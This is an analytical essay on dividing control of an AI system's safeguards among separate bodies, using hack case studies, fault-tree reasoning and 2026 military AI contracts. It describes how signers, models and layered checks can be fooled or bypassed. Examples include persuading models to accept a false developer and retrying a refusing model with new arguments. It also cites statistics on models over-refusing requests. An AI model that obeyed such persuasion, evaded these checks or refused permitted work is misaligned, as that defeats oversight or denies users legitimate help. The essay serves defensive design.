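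The signers' hardware devices should have provided a second source of information. But Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that such devices don't show the full meaning of what a person signs. Rivas and colleagues, who had to reconstruct what the signers saw, think the interface displayed the intended transfer, while the devices showed data so hard to read that the real and false requests looked much alike. They think a careful review could have exposed the difference, although Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of a similar form the month before.

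Three signatures therefore gave Bybit little more protection than one. The agency would have the same weakness if all three officials reviewed orders on screens that the serving software controlled. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests several checks that might have stopped the theft, including previewing a transaction's effect, reviewing the raw data outside the interface and delaying large withdrawals. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, recommends that each approval cover one exact effect in one exact state of the system, and that the system recheck the conditions just before acting. For the agency, a device from a separate supplier could read the order and display "all mobile service in the province off" before an official signs.

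Such a device wouldn't help if the officials understood the order but had false information about the situation. Suppose a fabricated intelligence report warns that bombers will use mobile phones to set off explosives across the province. Two officials approve the shutdown, knowing what it will do. The gate and the module verify both signatures, and the same report gives the model a good reason to comply. Cryptography can provide a signature that nobody can forge, but it can't ensure that the signed statement is true, a distinction drawn in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026).

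### The differences that remain

Persuasion has no effect on the sealed module, which is an advantage over the model. The conversation that led three models to accept a false developer in Abbas and Xu's study would not get past a signature check. If a forged record lacks the second signature, the module rejects it even when the model accepts it.

But the people who configure hardware and sign with it can be persuaded. The Wilson Center traces the Bybit theft to a developer who was deceived. The attackers then obtained genuine signatures from the devices without breaking into them. The module also can't detect an abnormal order, so if two officials sign an order to cut off the province on the eve of an election, it will sign too.

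The model might object to that order despite the signatures, which is the best reason to have a trained layer, but there is little evidence on how reliably it would do so. The closest evidence is *Blind Refusal* (2026), which tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of these requests. They engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, but this did not stop them from declining to help.

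These models seem to follow rules without much regard for whether the rules deserve to be followed. That tendency helps the agency when an approval is missing, because a model following the approval rule would refuse. But it also makes the model more likely to carry out an abnormal order that two officials have properly signed. However, the tests involved users who wanted to escape a rule, and a model might respond differently to an official who was abusing one.

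Training aimed directly at a problem may make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test reduced misbehavior on that test, but not in separate audits. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved behavior more broadly, even though this material was very different from the test. The agency would therefore learn little from testing its model on sample orders like those the model was trained on.

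The model's objection also matters only if the order has to go through the model. In the agency's design, the module signs any shutdown order that has two valid approvals, so someone who held those approvals could submit them through another program and bypass the model. Rivas and colleagues note that the Bybit attackers also submitted the signed transaction themselves, which they could do because the wallet required only the signatures.

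To close this gap, the module could require hardware-signed evidence that the approved model had received the order and agreed to carry it out. Sokolov's design includes the model's fingerprint in this kind of evidence, and Jin and colleagues' design covers the input and the reply, so combining the two could in principle supply what the module needs. A model that wrongly refused could then block a lawful shutdown. The agency would want a way to overrule the model, but whoever held that power could also overrule a justified refusal.

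## What one agency in control of all three layers can do

The power to overrule the model is most dangerous in the hands of people who also control the gate and the module. Suppose the hypothetical agency's director can have all three layers replaced, and the staff and suppliers must comply. (Actual contracts may give an agency more or less control than this.)

### Accidents and attacks

Backup equipment that works well against accidents may do little against an attacker. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that the value of a second copy of a safeguard depends on the attack, in response to the common objection that anyone who can defeat one copy can also defeat the other. Their example is the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find the address for a name. In principle, any one of the 13 can keep the service running. The table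 shows how much the other 12 help against different threats.

| Threat | Effect of having 13 servers |
|---|---|
| Fire, flood or a hardware fault at one site | All 13 almost never fail together |
| Physical attack on the buildings | The attacker needs nearly 13 times the effort |
| Guessing a different strong password for each server | The attacker needs about 13 times the effort |
| Massive attack from hijacked computers | An attack that disables one server may disable them all |
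| A flaw that opens a back door in every server | The attacker needs little extra effort |
| Corrupting one server so that it subverts the rest | The attacker has 13 ways in and needs only one |

In the last case, the extra servers make the system weaker. The agency could create the same problem by letting each layer's administrators push updates to the other two. An intruder could then reach all three layers by breaking into the easiest one.

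Attackers also choose which weaknesses to test. In the earlier example, two approval checkers that were both weak on expired approvals passed the same improper order 1.81% of the time, assuming that half of the improper orders had expired approvals. An attacker who learns about the weakness will send only orders with expired approvals, which will double the rate to about 3.6% without any change to the checkers. If the checkers had opposite weaknesses, the attacker would gain nothing by choosing which orders to send. Littlewood and Strigini therefore advise making each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others.

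Strengthening one safeguard can also lead an attacker to use a different method. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) describes a safe that a thief without special equipment can open most cheaply by bribing someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the thief switches to threats and can open the safe for $60,000.

The director's easiest route is to tell the staff to install new versions of the layers. Every component then works as designed and the agency's records show an authorized change, so engineers would not count it as a malfunction.

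### Minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a combination of failures or compromises that defeats the whole system, but would not if any one of them were missing. A minimal cut set with one item is a single point of failure.

In *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) analyze a pump that will burst a tank if it runs for more than 60 seconds. A pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should stop it if the switch fails. The system has five minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures just sufficient to burst the tank. Three of them pair a failure of the pressure switch with a failure of one part of the backup circuit. The other two are single failures. The tank itself can give way, or the relay that powers the pump can stick closed, in which case neither the switch nor the timer can stop the pump.

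With the handbook's illustrative failure rates, the relay accounts for 86% of the chance of a burst and the tank for 14%. The three pairs together account for less than 0.1%, so a better switch or timer would make almost no difference. Vesely and colleagues report that the most common mistake students make in this exercise is starting with the pressure switch, which makes them miss the relay. An analyst who started with the agency's gate could miss the director in the same way.

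Leave aside the shared roster and the other coupling factors for a moment. If three separate bodies control the layers, the stack has one minimal cut set:

- the software gate, the hardware layer and the trained disposition, all together

If one agency controls them all, the stack has that set and a second one:

- the agency's leadership

Vesely and colleagues estimate a system's chance of failure by adding up the chances of its minimal cut sets, which slightly overstates the total when the chances are small. The beta-factor model gave about 1.07% for the first set. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the leadership is behind an improper order and uses its control to defeat the layers. Adding this to the 1.07% gives a chance of joint failure of about 6%. Even if the layers never failed on their own, the chance would still be 5%.

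The 5% is invented, and no records exist to estimate it from. Littlewood and Strigini consider statistical extrapolation "close to impossible" for one-off attacks by hostile governments, and a first abuse by an agency's own head is at least as hard to predict. They still defend such calculations, because a probability can express strength of belief and the arithmetic can show which quantity matters most. With the agency's figures, c contributes more than all the layers' other failures once it exceeds about 1.1%. Somebody who distrusts the leadership enough to put c above that figure has reason to look first at who controls the layers, and otherwise to improve the layers first.

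The term also reduces the benefit of stacking. Without it, going from one layer to three cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 1.07%, a factor of about nine. With c at 5%, the chance of failure falls from 14.5% to 6%, a factor of less than 2.5.

The same director heads the agency from one order to the next, so a value of 5% does not mean that the layers will fail on one improper order in twenty. The term is irrelevant for years if the director is honest, but under a dishonest director the layers give no protection against any order the director cares about. The risk probably also rises during a disputed election or a power struggle, when an improper shutdown would do the most harm.

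### Three attackers

Schneier argues that "secure" means little until somebody asks "Secure from whom?" Attackers differ in skill, access, money and willingness to take risks. If an attack requires several steps, the attacker needs the resources for all of them, but an attacker who has a choice of routes needs only enough for the easiest. Three layers therefore offer little protection against somebody who can go around them all, even if breaking all three would take a lot of resources.

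The next table compares three attackers who want to shut down the province's phones. The percentages are again invented, on the assumption that each layer stops 90% of attempts by anyone who has no control over it.

| Attacker | Chance of success against the software gate alone | Chance of success against all three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | 10% | About 1% |
| Administrator of the serving software | 100% | About 10% |
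| The agency's leadership, if the staff obey | 100% | 100% |

The intruder has to get past three safeguards, and the 1% allows for some shared causes. The administrator controls both the gate and the record that the model reads, so only the hardware module still provides protection. The full stack lowers either attacker's chance of success about tenfold.

The result for an insider depends heavily on their access. A duty officer who can only type in orders has little advantage over an outsider, while a technician who runs the update channel for all three layers can do nearly everything the director can. The agency could bring the technician's result closer to the administrator's by splitting the job among several people. It can't limit the director this way while everyone who shares the job answers to the director.

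### The effective threshold

Concentrated control also helps outsiders, because an intruder who breaks into the controlling organization gains its powers. This happened in March 2022 at Ronin, a cryptocurrency network that the company Sky Mavis created for its game Axie Infinity. Fortune (2022) reports that every deposit or withdrawal needed approval from five of Ronin's nine validators, which are computers that hold signing keys.

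Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's own account of the theft, explains how the attackers got the fifth signature. In November 2021, the game had so many users that Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO, an organization linked to the game, to help process free transactions. The DAO let the company sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The attackers tricked one Sky Mavis employee, worked their way through the company's systems to its four validators, and used the old permission to get the DAO's signature.

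The attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) puts the loss at about $600 million. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and noticed the theft only six days later. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers based in North Korea.

The effective threshold is the number of separately controlled parties whose consent is needed in practice. Ronin's rule required five signatures, but Sky Mavis could produce all five through its own systems, so the effective threshold was one. If somebody had withdrawn the DAO's permission, the company would have had four signatures and needed one from another party, making the effective threshold two. It would have been five only if nine separate parties had each held one key.

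Unlike the Bybit attackers, the thieves at Ronin didn't need to deceive any signers, because the company's systems could produce the signatures.

After the theft, Sky Mavis said that it would require eight of nine signatures and add more validators. If the company holds four keys and five other parties hold one each, an eight-of-nine rule has an effective threshold of five. But any two validators can block every withdrawal, by refusing to sign or by breaking down. Littlewood and Strigini describe this as a general trade-off in voting systems. Requiring a larger majority makes it harder for compromised parties to win a vote, but also harder for honest ones to reach a decision. Adding validators raises the effective threshold only if new parties control them.

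The agency's rule requires approval from two of three officials. If the director can dismiss the operations commander and appoint somebody more willing, the director may control both approvals, and one person's decision would then be enough. Requiring five of seven officials to approve would not help if the director appointed all seven.

Even independent officials can't raise the effective threshold if the director can change the rule or the layers that enforce it. An order can get through by satisfying the rule or by replacing it, and the effective threshold is the fewest parties needed to do either. If two independent officials must approve an order but the director alone can install a gate, a module and a model that require no approval, the effective threshold is one.

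### Habits that defeat an organization's own checks

A single organization can also defeat its own safeguards by accident. On August 30, 2007, a US Air Force B-52 carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The pilots didn't know the warheads were on board, and nobody missed them for more than 36 hours.

The bomber was supposed to carry 12 cruise missiles without warheads, on two racks of six. According to the *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, staff at Minot had decided to replace one of the racks with another. They changed the movement plan, but the documents that crews used for daily work still listed the original rack, whose warheads nobody had removed.

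The procedures required four groups to check what the missiles contained. The crew that opened the storage building, the convoy crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew all failed to follow them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008) reports that the aircrew inspected only one of the two racks, which happened to be the harmless one. If each of four independent checks missed one mistake in ten, all four would miss only one in 10,000.

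The checks were not independent, because the crews shared shortcuts. The first check should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before other work began, but to save time, crews had started connecting the trailer to its tow vehicle before the check ended. Crews had once marked racks without warheads by putting signs on several sides and a ring of orange cones around them, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signed record of serial numbers each time bomber weapons passed from one crew to the next. Some crew members thought an instruction to "verify" the contents did not require them to look.

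Having more people involved did not help much either. At a hearing on the incident, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), an Air Force general agreed that about 25 people had failed in a duty. According to the committee's chairman, a deputy maintenance chief noticed that it was the wrong rack but did not tell a supervisor.

Minot had passed all its previous inspections, but the Defense Science Board found that inspectors from outside the crews had failed to detect the shortcuts. The convoy crew at Barksdale discovered the warheads by following the written procedure. That crew was also part of the Air Force, but it worked at a different base and had not learned Minot's shortcuts for this check. The bases differed only partly, since the Air Force's own investigation found breakdowns in discipline at both.

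Shortcuts could spread through the AI agency in the same way. Under pressure to install an update, the gate's engineers might skip a test because they expect the module to catch any mistake. The module's engineers might skip theirs because the gate has already passed the order, and the model's testers might assume that both other layers work. Each team's decision would seem reasonable by itself, and a manager responsible for all three might welcome the time saved. Managers in separate organizations could make the same mistake, but one manager's tolerance for shortcuts would not affect every layer.

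### Whether an agency acts as one

An agency's leadership is a single point of failure only if the staff do as they are told. The director probably can't write the gate's code, administer the module's keys or retrain a language model, and so needs people who can. These people can refuse, as soldiers can refuse to join a coup. Davidson and colleagues add that whistleblowers make it harder for companies to get away with misconduct.

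Stacking strengthens this check. The director needs more staff to defeat three layers than to defeat one, so more people have a chance to refuse or to warn somebody outside. The work also takes longer and leaves more records, such as a new fingerprint for the gate's code, a change to the module's keys and a training run for the model.

Suppose changing each layer takes four people, and each of them has a 20% chance of refusing in a way that stops the plan. If they decide independently, all four agree 41% of the time, and all 12 people needed to change three layers agree only 7% of the time. The leadership's contribution to the chance of joint failure then falls from 5% to about 0.3%, and the total from 6% to about 1.4%. These figures are invented, like c, but they show that three layers under one agency could offer real protection even against its leadership.

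For this to work, a refusal has to stop the plan, but a director who can replace whoever refuses may only be delayed. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still mattered, because they helped cause a public outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor. A similar outcry after a phone shutdown might come too late, and people would find it harder to organize without phones.

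The staff also have to understand what they are doing. A director could prevent this by presenting each change as routine maintenance and spreading the work over several months, so that each engineer saw only one harmless-looking part. Records help only if somebody outside the director's control reads them in time. At Ronin, nobody noticed the theft of $600 million for six days.

People will not always decide independently, either. If the director shows all 12 the same false intelligence report, or punishes the first one who objects, most of them may go along. The director may also need the cooperation of far fewer people than the agency employs. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, because other forces did not intervene. Similarly, the director needs only the few people with access to the three layers, and can choose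 who gets that access.

Automation weakens the check further because the director may no longer need 12 people if AI agents maintain the layers. Davidson and colleagues warn that an entire AI workforce could consist of copies of one system. Twelve copies of the same model, given the same instructions and information, would probably all comply or all refuse. If the model has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all 12 copies comply is about 80%, compared with 7% for the 12 independent people. The total chance of joint failure then rises again to about 5%, or back to 6% if the agency has trained the model to obey the director.

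A model could also be a better safeguard than the staff it replaces. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI systems used for AI research refuse to help anyone get around security or build a hidden loyalty into a model. If a model reliably did this, all its copies would refuse, even when frightened employees might give in. But the director also decides which model does the maintenance and how it is trained. Davidson and colleagues add that a leader with exclusive access to powerful AI advisers could use them to find arguments that persuade other AI systems to cooperate. An engineer who has refused an order will remember it and may warn colleagues, but the director can restart a model that has refused, delete the conversation and try a different argument.

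## Who controls each layer in current military AI contracts

In the hypothetical agency, the suppliers must replace a layer whenever the director tells them to. Real suppliers' freedom to refuse depends on their contracts. The best-documented cases are the 2026 dealings of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

These contracts concern limits on use, such as a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. No public evidence indicates that any of them requires several people to approve a command before it takes effect, let alone that software, hardware and training all enforce such a rule. But the contracts show who can change which safeguard. A company or agency that can loosen a filter against surveillance could probably loosen an approval check in the same software.

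Much of the record is secret. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records that the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the Pentagon. They cover deals that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and later changes to those deals. Many pages are heavily redacted, and the only contract for classified networks in the records is OpenAI's. Most other evidence comes from company statements, court records and news reports.

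### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI agreed on February 27, 2026 to supply models for the department's classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes four protections, which the company calls a "multi-layered approach":

- The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a weapon.
- OpenAI runs the safety software around the models, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses.
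- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government.
- The contract restricts domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some automated decisions.

OpenAI adds that it isn't supplying models without safety training.

Most of these protections last only as long as OpenAI wants them to. The company updates the classifiers, so it could also relax them. It decides how to train its models, whether to offer them for edge devices and whether to keep its staff on the project. The government also has some power over the staff because it grants their clearances.

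OpenAI and the department can quickly tighten or loosen the contract's limits if both agree. By March 2 they had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses commercially acquired personal data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

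If OpenAI's account is right, the department can't switch off the company's safeguards by itself, which is a real check on the department. But OpenAI's management could weaken all four protections if the department agreed, so they are not under separate control.

The cleared staff may also be less independent than they appear. They could notice misuse that a classifier misses, but they work alongside the people they are supposed to check. Biddle reports that all four of the 2025 agreements provide for the company and the department to exchange information. Like the Boeing employees who did certification work, the cleared staff could come under pressure, in their case from a large customer.

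One clause comes fairly close to an approval rule. It forbids using the AI to take over "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under existing law or policy. A single person's approval would satisfy this clause unless another rule requires more. The clause doesn't apply if no law or policy requires human approval.

Policies can also change, including the directive on autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text gives a date for that directive but not for the "law, regulation, or Department policy" that determines when a human must control a weapon, so the department's lawyers might read that phrase as including later changes.

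OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms. Ending it would stop further use but would not undo an order the system had already carried out.

The limits may also depend on how a model reaches the department. TechRadar reports that the Pentagon once used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service while OpenAI's terms banned military use. Microsoft had a license to the technology, and its service was not subject to the same policies.

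### A request for "minimal refusal rates"

The department also tried to influence how often OpenAI's model refuses. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, describes P00003, an update to OpenAI's 2025 contract. The update calls for a version of the technology with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained it through the same lawsuit. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version of P00003.

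OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase is in the final contract. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft, and that the department had removed the phrase after the company rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. It is still unclear which version is in force.

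On either account, the department asked for a model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI's account is right, the company used its control of training to reject the request. If the released text is the final version, OpenAI had agreed to reduce refusals three weeks before it announced its layered protections.

A customer can have innocent reasons for wanting fewer refusals. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit by Anthropic, mentions that in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

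But a low refusal rate is a poor target for a model that is supposed to enforce an approval rule. Suppose the hypothetical agency's model receives 10,000 orders, ten of which lack a second approval. A model that refuses exactly those ten would have a refusal rate of 0.1% and score worse than one that refuses nothing and so gives no protection. The agency would have to count justified and unjustified refusals separately.

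### Google's agreement

Google reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified AI work in April 2026. The text isn't public, and the reported terms come mainly from The Information, a technology news site. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of that report, Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The agreement reportedly gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

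Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* contrasts these terms with the "full discretion" that OpenAI says it has over its safeguards. The department would presumably still need Google's engineers to make the changes. But if the reports are accurate, Google has agreed to them in advance, and refusing a request could breach the contract.

Filters are usually part of the serving software, so the reported term covers at least some of that layer. It is unknown whether "safety settings" also include the model's training.

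The agreement reportedly advises against using AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate human oversight and control". The quoted wording doesn't specify how many people must approve an action or who decides whether their oversight is appropriate. Critics told Axios that such commitments are not legally binding. A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the principle.

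Some Google staff objected to the deal, including Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who had spent two months trying to prevent it and called its terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Fortune, 2026). The deal went ahead anyway. Engineers with access to the filters would have more power than Turner did because they could refuse to change the filters, but Google could assign the work to someone else.

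### Anthropic's refusal and exclusion

Anthropic's arrangement with the department divided control of the layers more than these two do. From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's part in deployment ended when it handed over the model. After that, the company could not access, change or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts. To change the model's behavior, Anthropic had to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department tested before the department could use it.

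The court also described three protections on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and requires users to accept a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the safeguards could not intervene and only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. The usage policy was purely a contract term, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it. Of the three, only the training could make Claude Gov refuse an order.

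This fits OpenAI's criticism that other companies relied mainly on usage policies in their national security work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, according to a press report cited by the court. The companies are rivals, and no outside test of OpenAI's safeguards on classified networks appears to be public.

#### The dispute

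Anthropic's usage policy banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the Defense Department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include a similar term. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two bans because it considered Claude unsafe for either use.

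On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said the department had other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day.

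One offer during the talks resembled multi-party authorization. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic proposed in December 2025 that the department could call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. Michael later described this as giving Anthropic an "approval role in the operational decision chain" and cited it as a risk. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Michael's worry still has some force, because waiting for an unelected company to answer could delay the military during an attack.

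#### The court cases

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation made under one of those laws, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing its views. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access to deployed models.

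On September 25, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. In the opinion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

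The two courts' descriptions of control are compatible, because Anthropic could not access a copy of the model already in use but would train the next one. An agency that wants up-to-date models has to keep accepting newly trained ones from its supplier, and its tests may not reveal every change from that training. Lawfare reports that the government was concerned about "undisclosed guardrails" in Anthropic's products.

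The ruling could discourage suppliers from training models to refuse orders that lack a second approval. The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter, because the definition of a supply chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does". The department might therefore call such refusals a supply chain risk if it had not asked for them, though the court did not consider such a case. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation.

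On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely, given the court's record in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by early December, so the exclusion remains in place.

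#### The replacement of Claude

In March, the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Maven, a military data system made by Palantir, had moved months earlier, and by September its users had models from OpenAI and xAI.

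The department therefore lost several months of work because of Anthropic's refusal, but the company did not gain a lasting veto. Like the officials who refused Nixon's order in 1973, Anthropic could decline to take part but could not stop somebody else from agreeing. Whether its two limits survive depends on the companies that replaced it. OpenAI says it has the same two limits, plus a third on high-stakes automated decisions.

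Technical control doesn't explain why the department excluded Anthropic and signed with OpenAI. OpenAI says it can update the safeguards on a system in use, which Anthropic could not do on Claude Gov. But OpenAI accepted a contract for "all lawful purposes", and the appeals court attributed Anthropic's exclusion to its refusal of a contract term. The district court attributed the exclusion to retaliation.

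### A choice of suppliers

Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. Tom's Hardware reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, also said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies that will supply classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

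Having several suppliers protects the department if one of them fails, falls behind or refuses its terms. But a department official who can choose among models needs only one that will comply with an improper order. Having several therefore adds a layer of protection against such orders only if more than one model must accept a command.

Suppose an agency has three models that each refuse 90% of improper orders and make mistakes independently. The table shows how often an improper order succeeds.

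| Arrangement | Chance that an improper order succeeds |
|---|---|
| One model | 10% |
| Three models, any one of which can carry out the order | 27% |
| Three models, all of which must agree | 0.1% |

In the second arrangement, the order fails only if all three models refuse it, which happens 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 90% for a single model. Buying more models has therefore made the agency less safe. In practice, the official would soon learn which model refuses least and use that one.

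The 0.1% figure is optimistic because models tend to make the same mistakes. The three Anthropic judges that Yang tested gave about as much protection as 1.46 independent layers. With that much overlap, an order that needed all three models' agreement would succeed about 3.5% of the time, roughly a third of the single-model rate. The department has not announced any such requirement.

### Control of each layer

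The next table summarizes what is publicly known about who controls each layer. The entry for Anthropic describes Claude Gov before the department began to remove it.

| Arrangement | Hardware | Serving software | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In the cloud; operator and key holders unknown | OpenAI runs the safeguards; control of the rest unknown | OpenAI; accounts conflict on whether it agreed to "minimal refusal rates" |
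| Google, as reported | Unknown | Google must help adjust filters on request; control of the rest unknown | Google; unknown whether the department can request changes |
| Anthropic (Claude Gov) | Cloud providers or the department; exact division unknown | Partner companies and the department; exact division unknown | Anthropic; new versions needed testing and approval before use |
| The department's other suppliers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

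Suppose the hypothetical agency put its approval rule in both the serving software and the model. If it bought the system on OpenAI's terms, the agency could not remove the rule from either layer on its own, but OpenAI could weaken both layers. An intruder who took over OpenAI's systems might be able to do the same. On the terms reported for Google, the agency could request changes to the software, and Google would have to help make them.

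Under Anthropic's former terms, the agency and its contractors would control the software and Anthropic would control the training, which is the closest of the three to separate control. But the agency could still replace Claude with a model that did not enforce the rule, then change the software. If the agency's leadership could order both changes, the effective threshold would be one. The department's experience suggests, however, that replacing a model across a large organization takes months.

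The hardware column has the most gaps. No public information indicates that any of these arrangements includes a device like the agency's sealed module. Without one, whoever controls the serving software also controls the last technical check before an order goes out.

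## Dividing control among separate bodies, and what it costs

Two US government programs already divide safeguards so that one failure or theft should not defeat them. In one, several agencies share control of nuclear weapons, and in the other, two layers of encryption, often from different manufacturers, protect classified data. Both programs show which shared causes of failure can remain after safeguards are divided, though neither was designed to control an AI system.

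### Nuclear weapons

The Department of Defense requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it, and never otherwise. To help prevent unauthorized detonation, many weapons have a coded lock, called a permissive action link, that stops anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. Different bodies handle the locks, the codes and the weapons.

| Task | Body |
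|---|---|
| Designing and producing the weapons and their locks | National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy |
| Producing and distributing the codes | National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense |
| Holding the weapons for most of their lives | Department of Defense |
| Authorizing their use | The President |

The evidence on who makes the nuclear codes comes mainly from journalism. The Week's *Generating the nuclear codes and more* reports that NSA workers at a site in Maryland oversee an automated process that produces them. NIST's *Nuclear Command and Control Information Assurance Material*, a glossary entry taken from an NSA policy, is consistent with this but doesn't name the producer.

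The division works best against thieves and rogue insiders, because neither a soldier who steals a weapon nor an NSA employee who steals a code has both. But someone who holds a weapon long enough might get around the lock. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes its safeguards as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use.

The bodies also share superiors. The NSA and the forces that hold the weapons both report to the Secretary of Defense, and the Secretaries of Defense and Energy report to the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the nuclear command network has 250 separate systems, spread across many parts of the military. All of them support the authority of the President, and a Department of Defense instruction of December 2024 affirms that only the President can authorize nuclear use.

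The locks and codes therefore don't protect against a reckless order from the President, because that order satisfies the rule. Officers might refuse an illegal order, but no second official has to approve a lawful one. The hypothetical agency could copy the separation of locks, codes and weapons, but it would need a different arrangement at the top to guard against its own director.

### Two layers of encryption

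The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) program lets government bodies protect classified data with commercial products. *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* describes designs that send data through two encrypted tunnels, one inside the other. A laptop encrypts a message for the inner tunnel, then encrypts the result for the outer one. A spy who breaks the outer layer finds only more encrypted data. Another design puts two layers of encryption on stored files.

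The program originally called for a different manufacturer for each layer. The NSA now also accepts one manufacturer for both layers if the products are different enough. The company must document what the two products share, including encryption hardware, operating systems, software libraries and development teams. The code must differ significantly, and the supply-chain risk must be no greater than with two companies. The NSA then decides whether the layers count as independent.

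This review is a search for coupling factors, which reveals more than comparing company names does. The NSA still accepts different manufacturers as sufficient, but two companies can build on the same library. In 2014, the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a free encryption library, exposed products from many companies at once.

Other shared causes remain even when the code is completely different:

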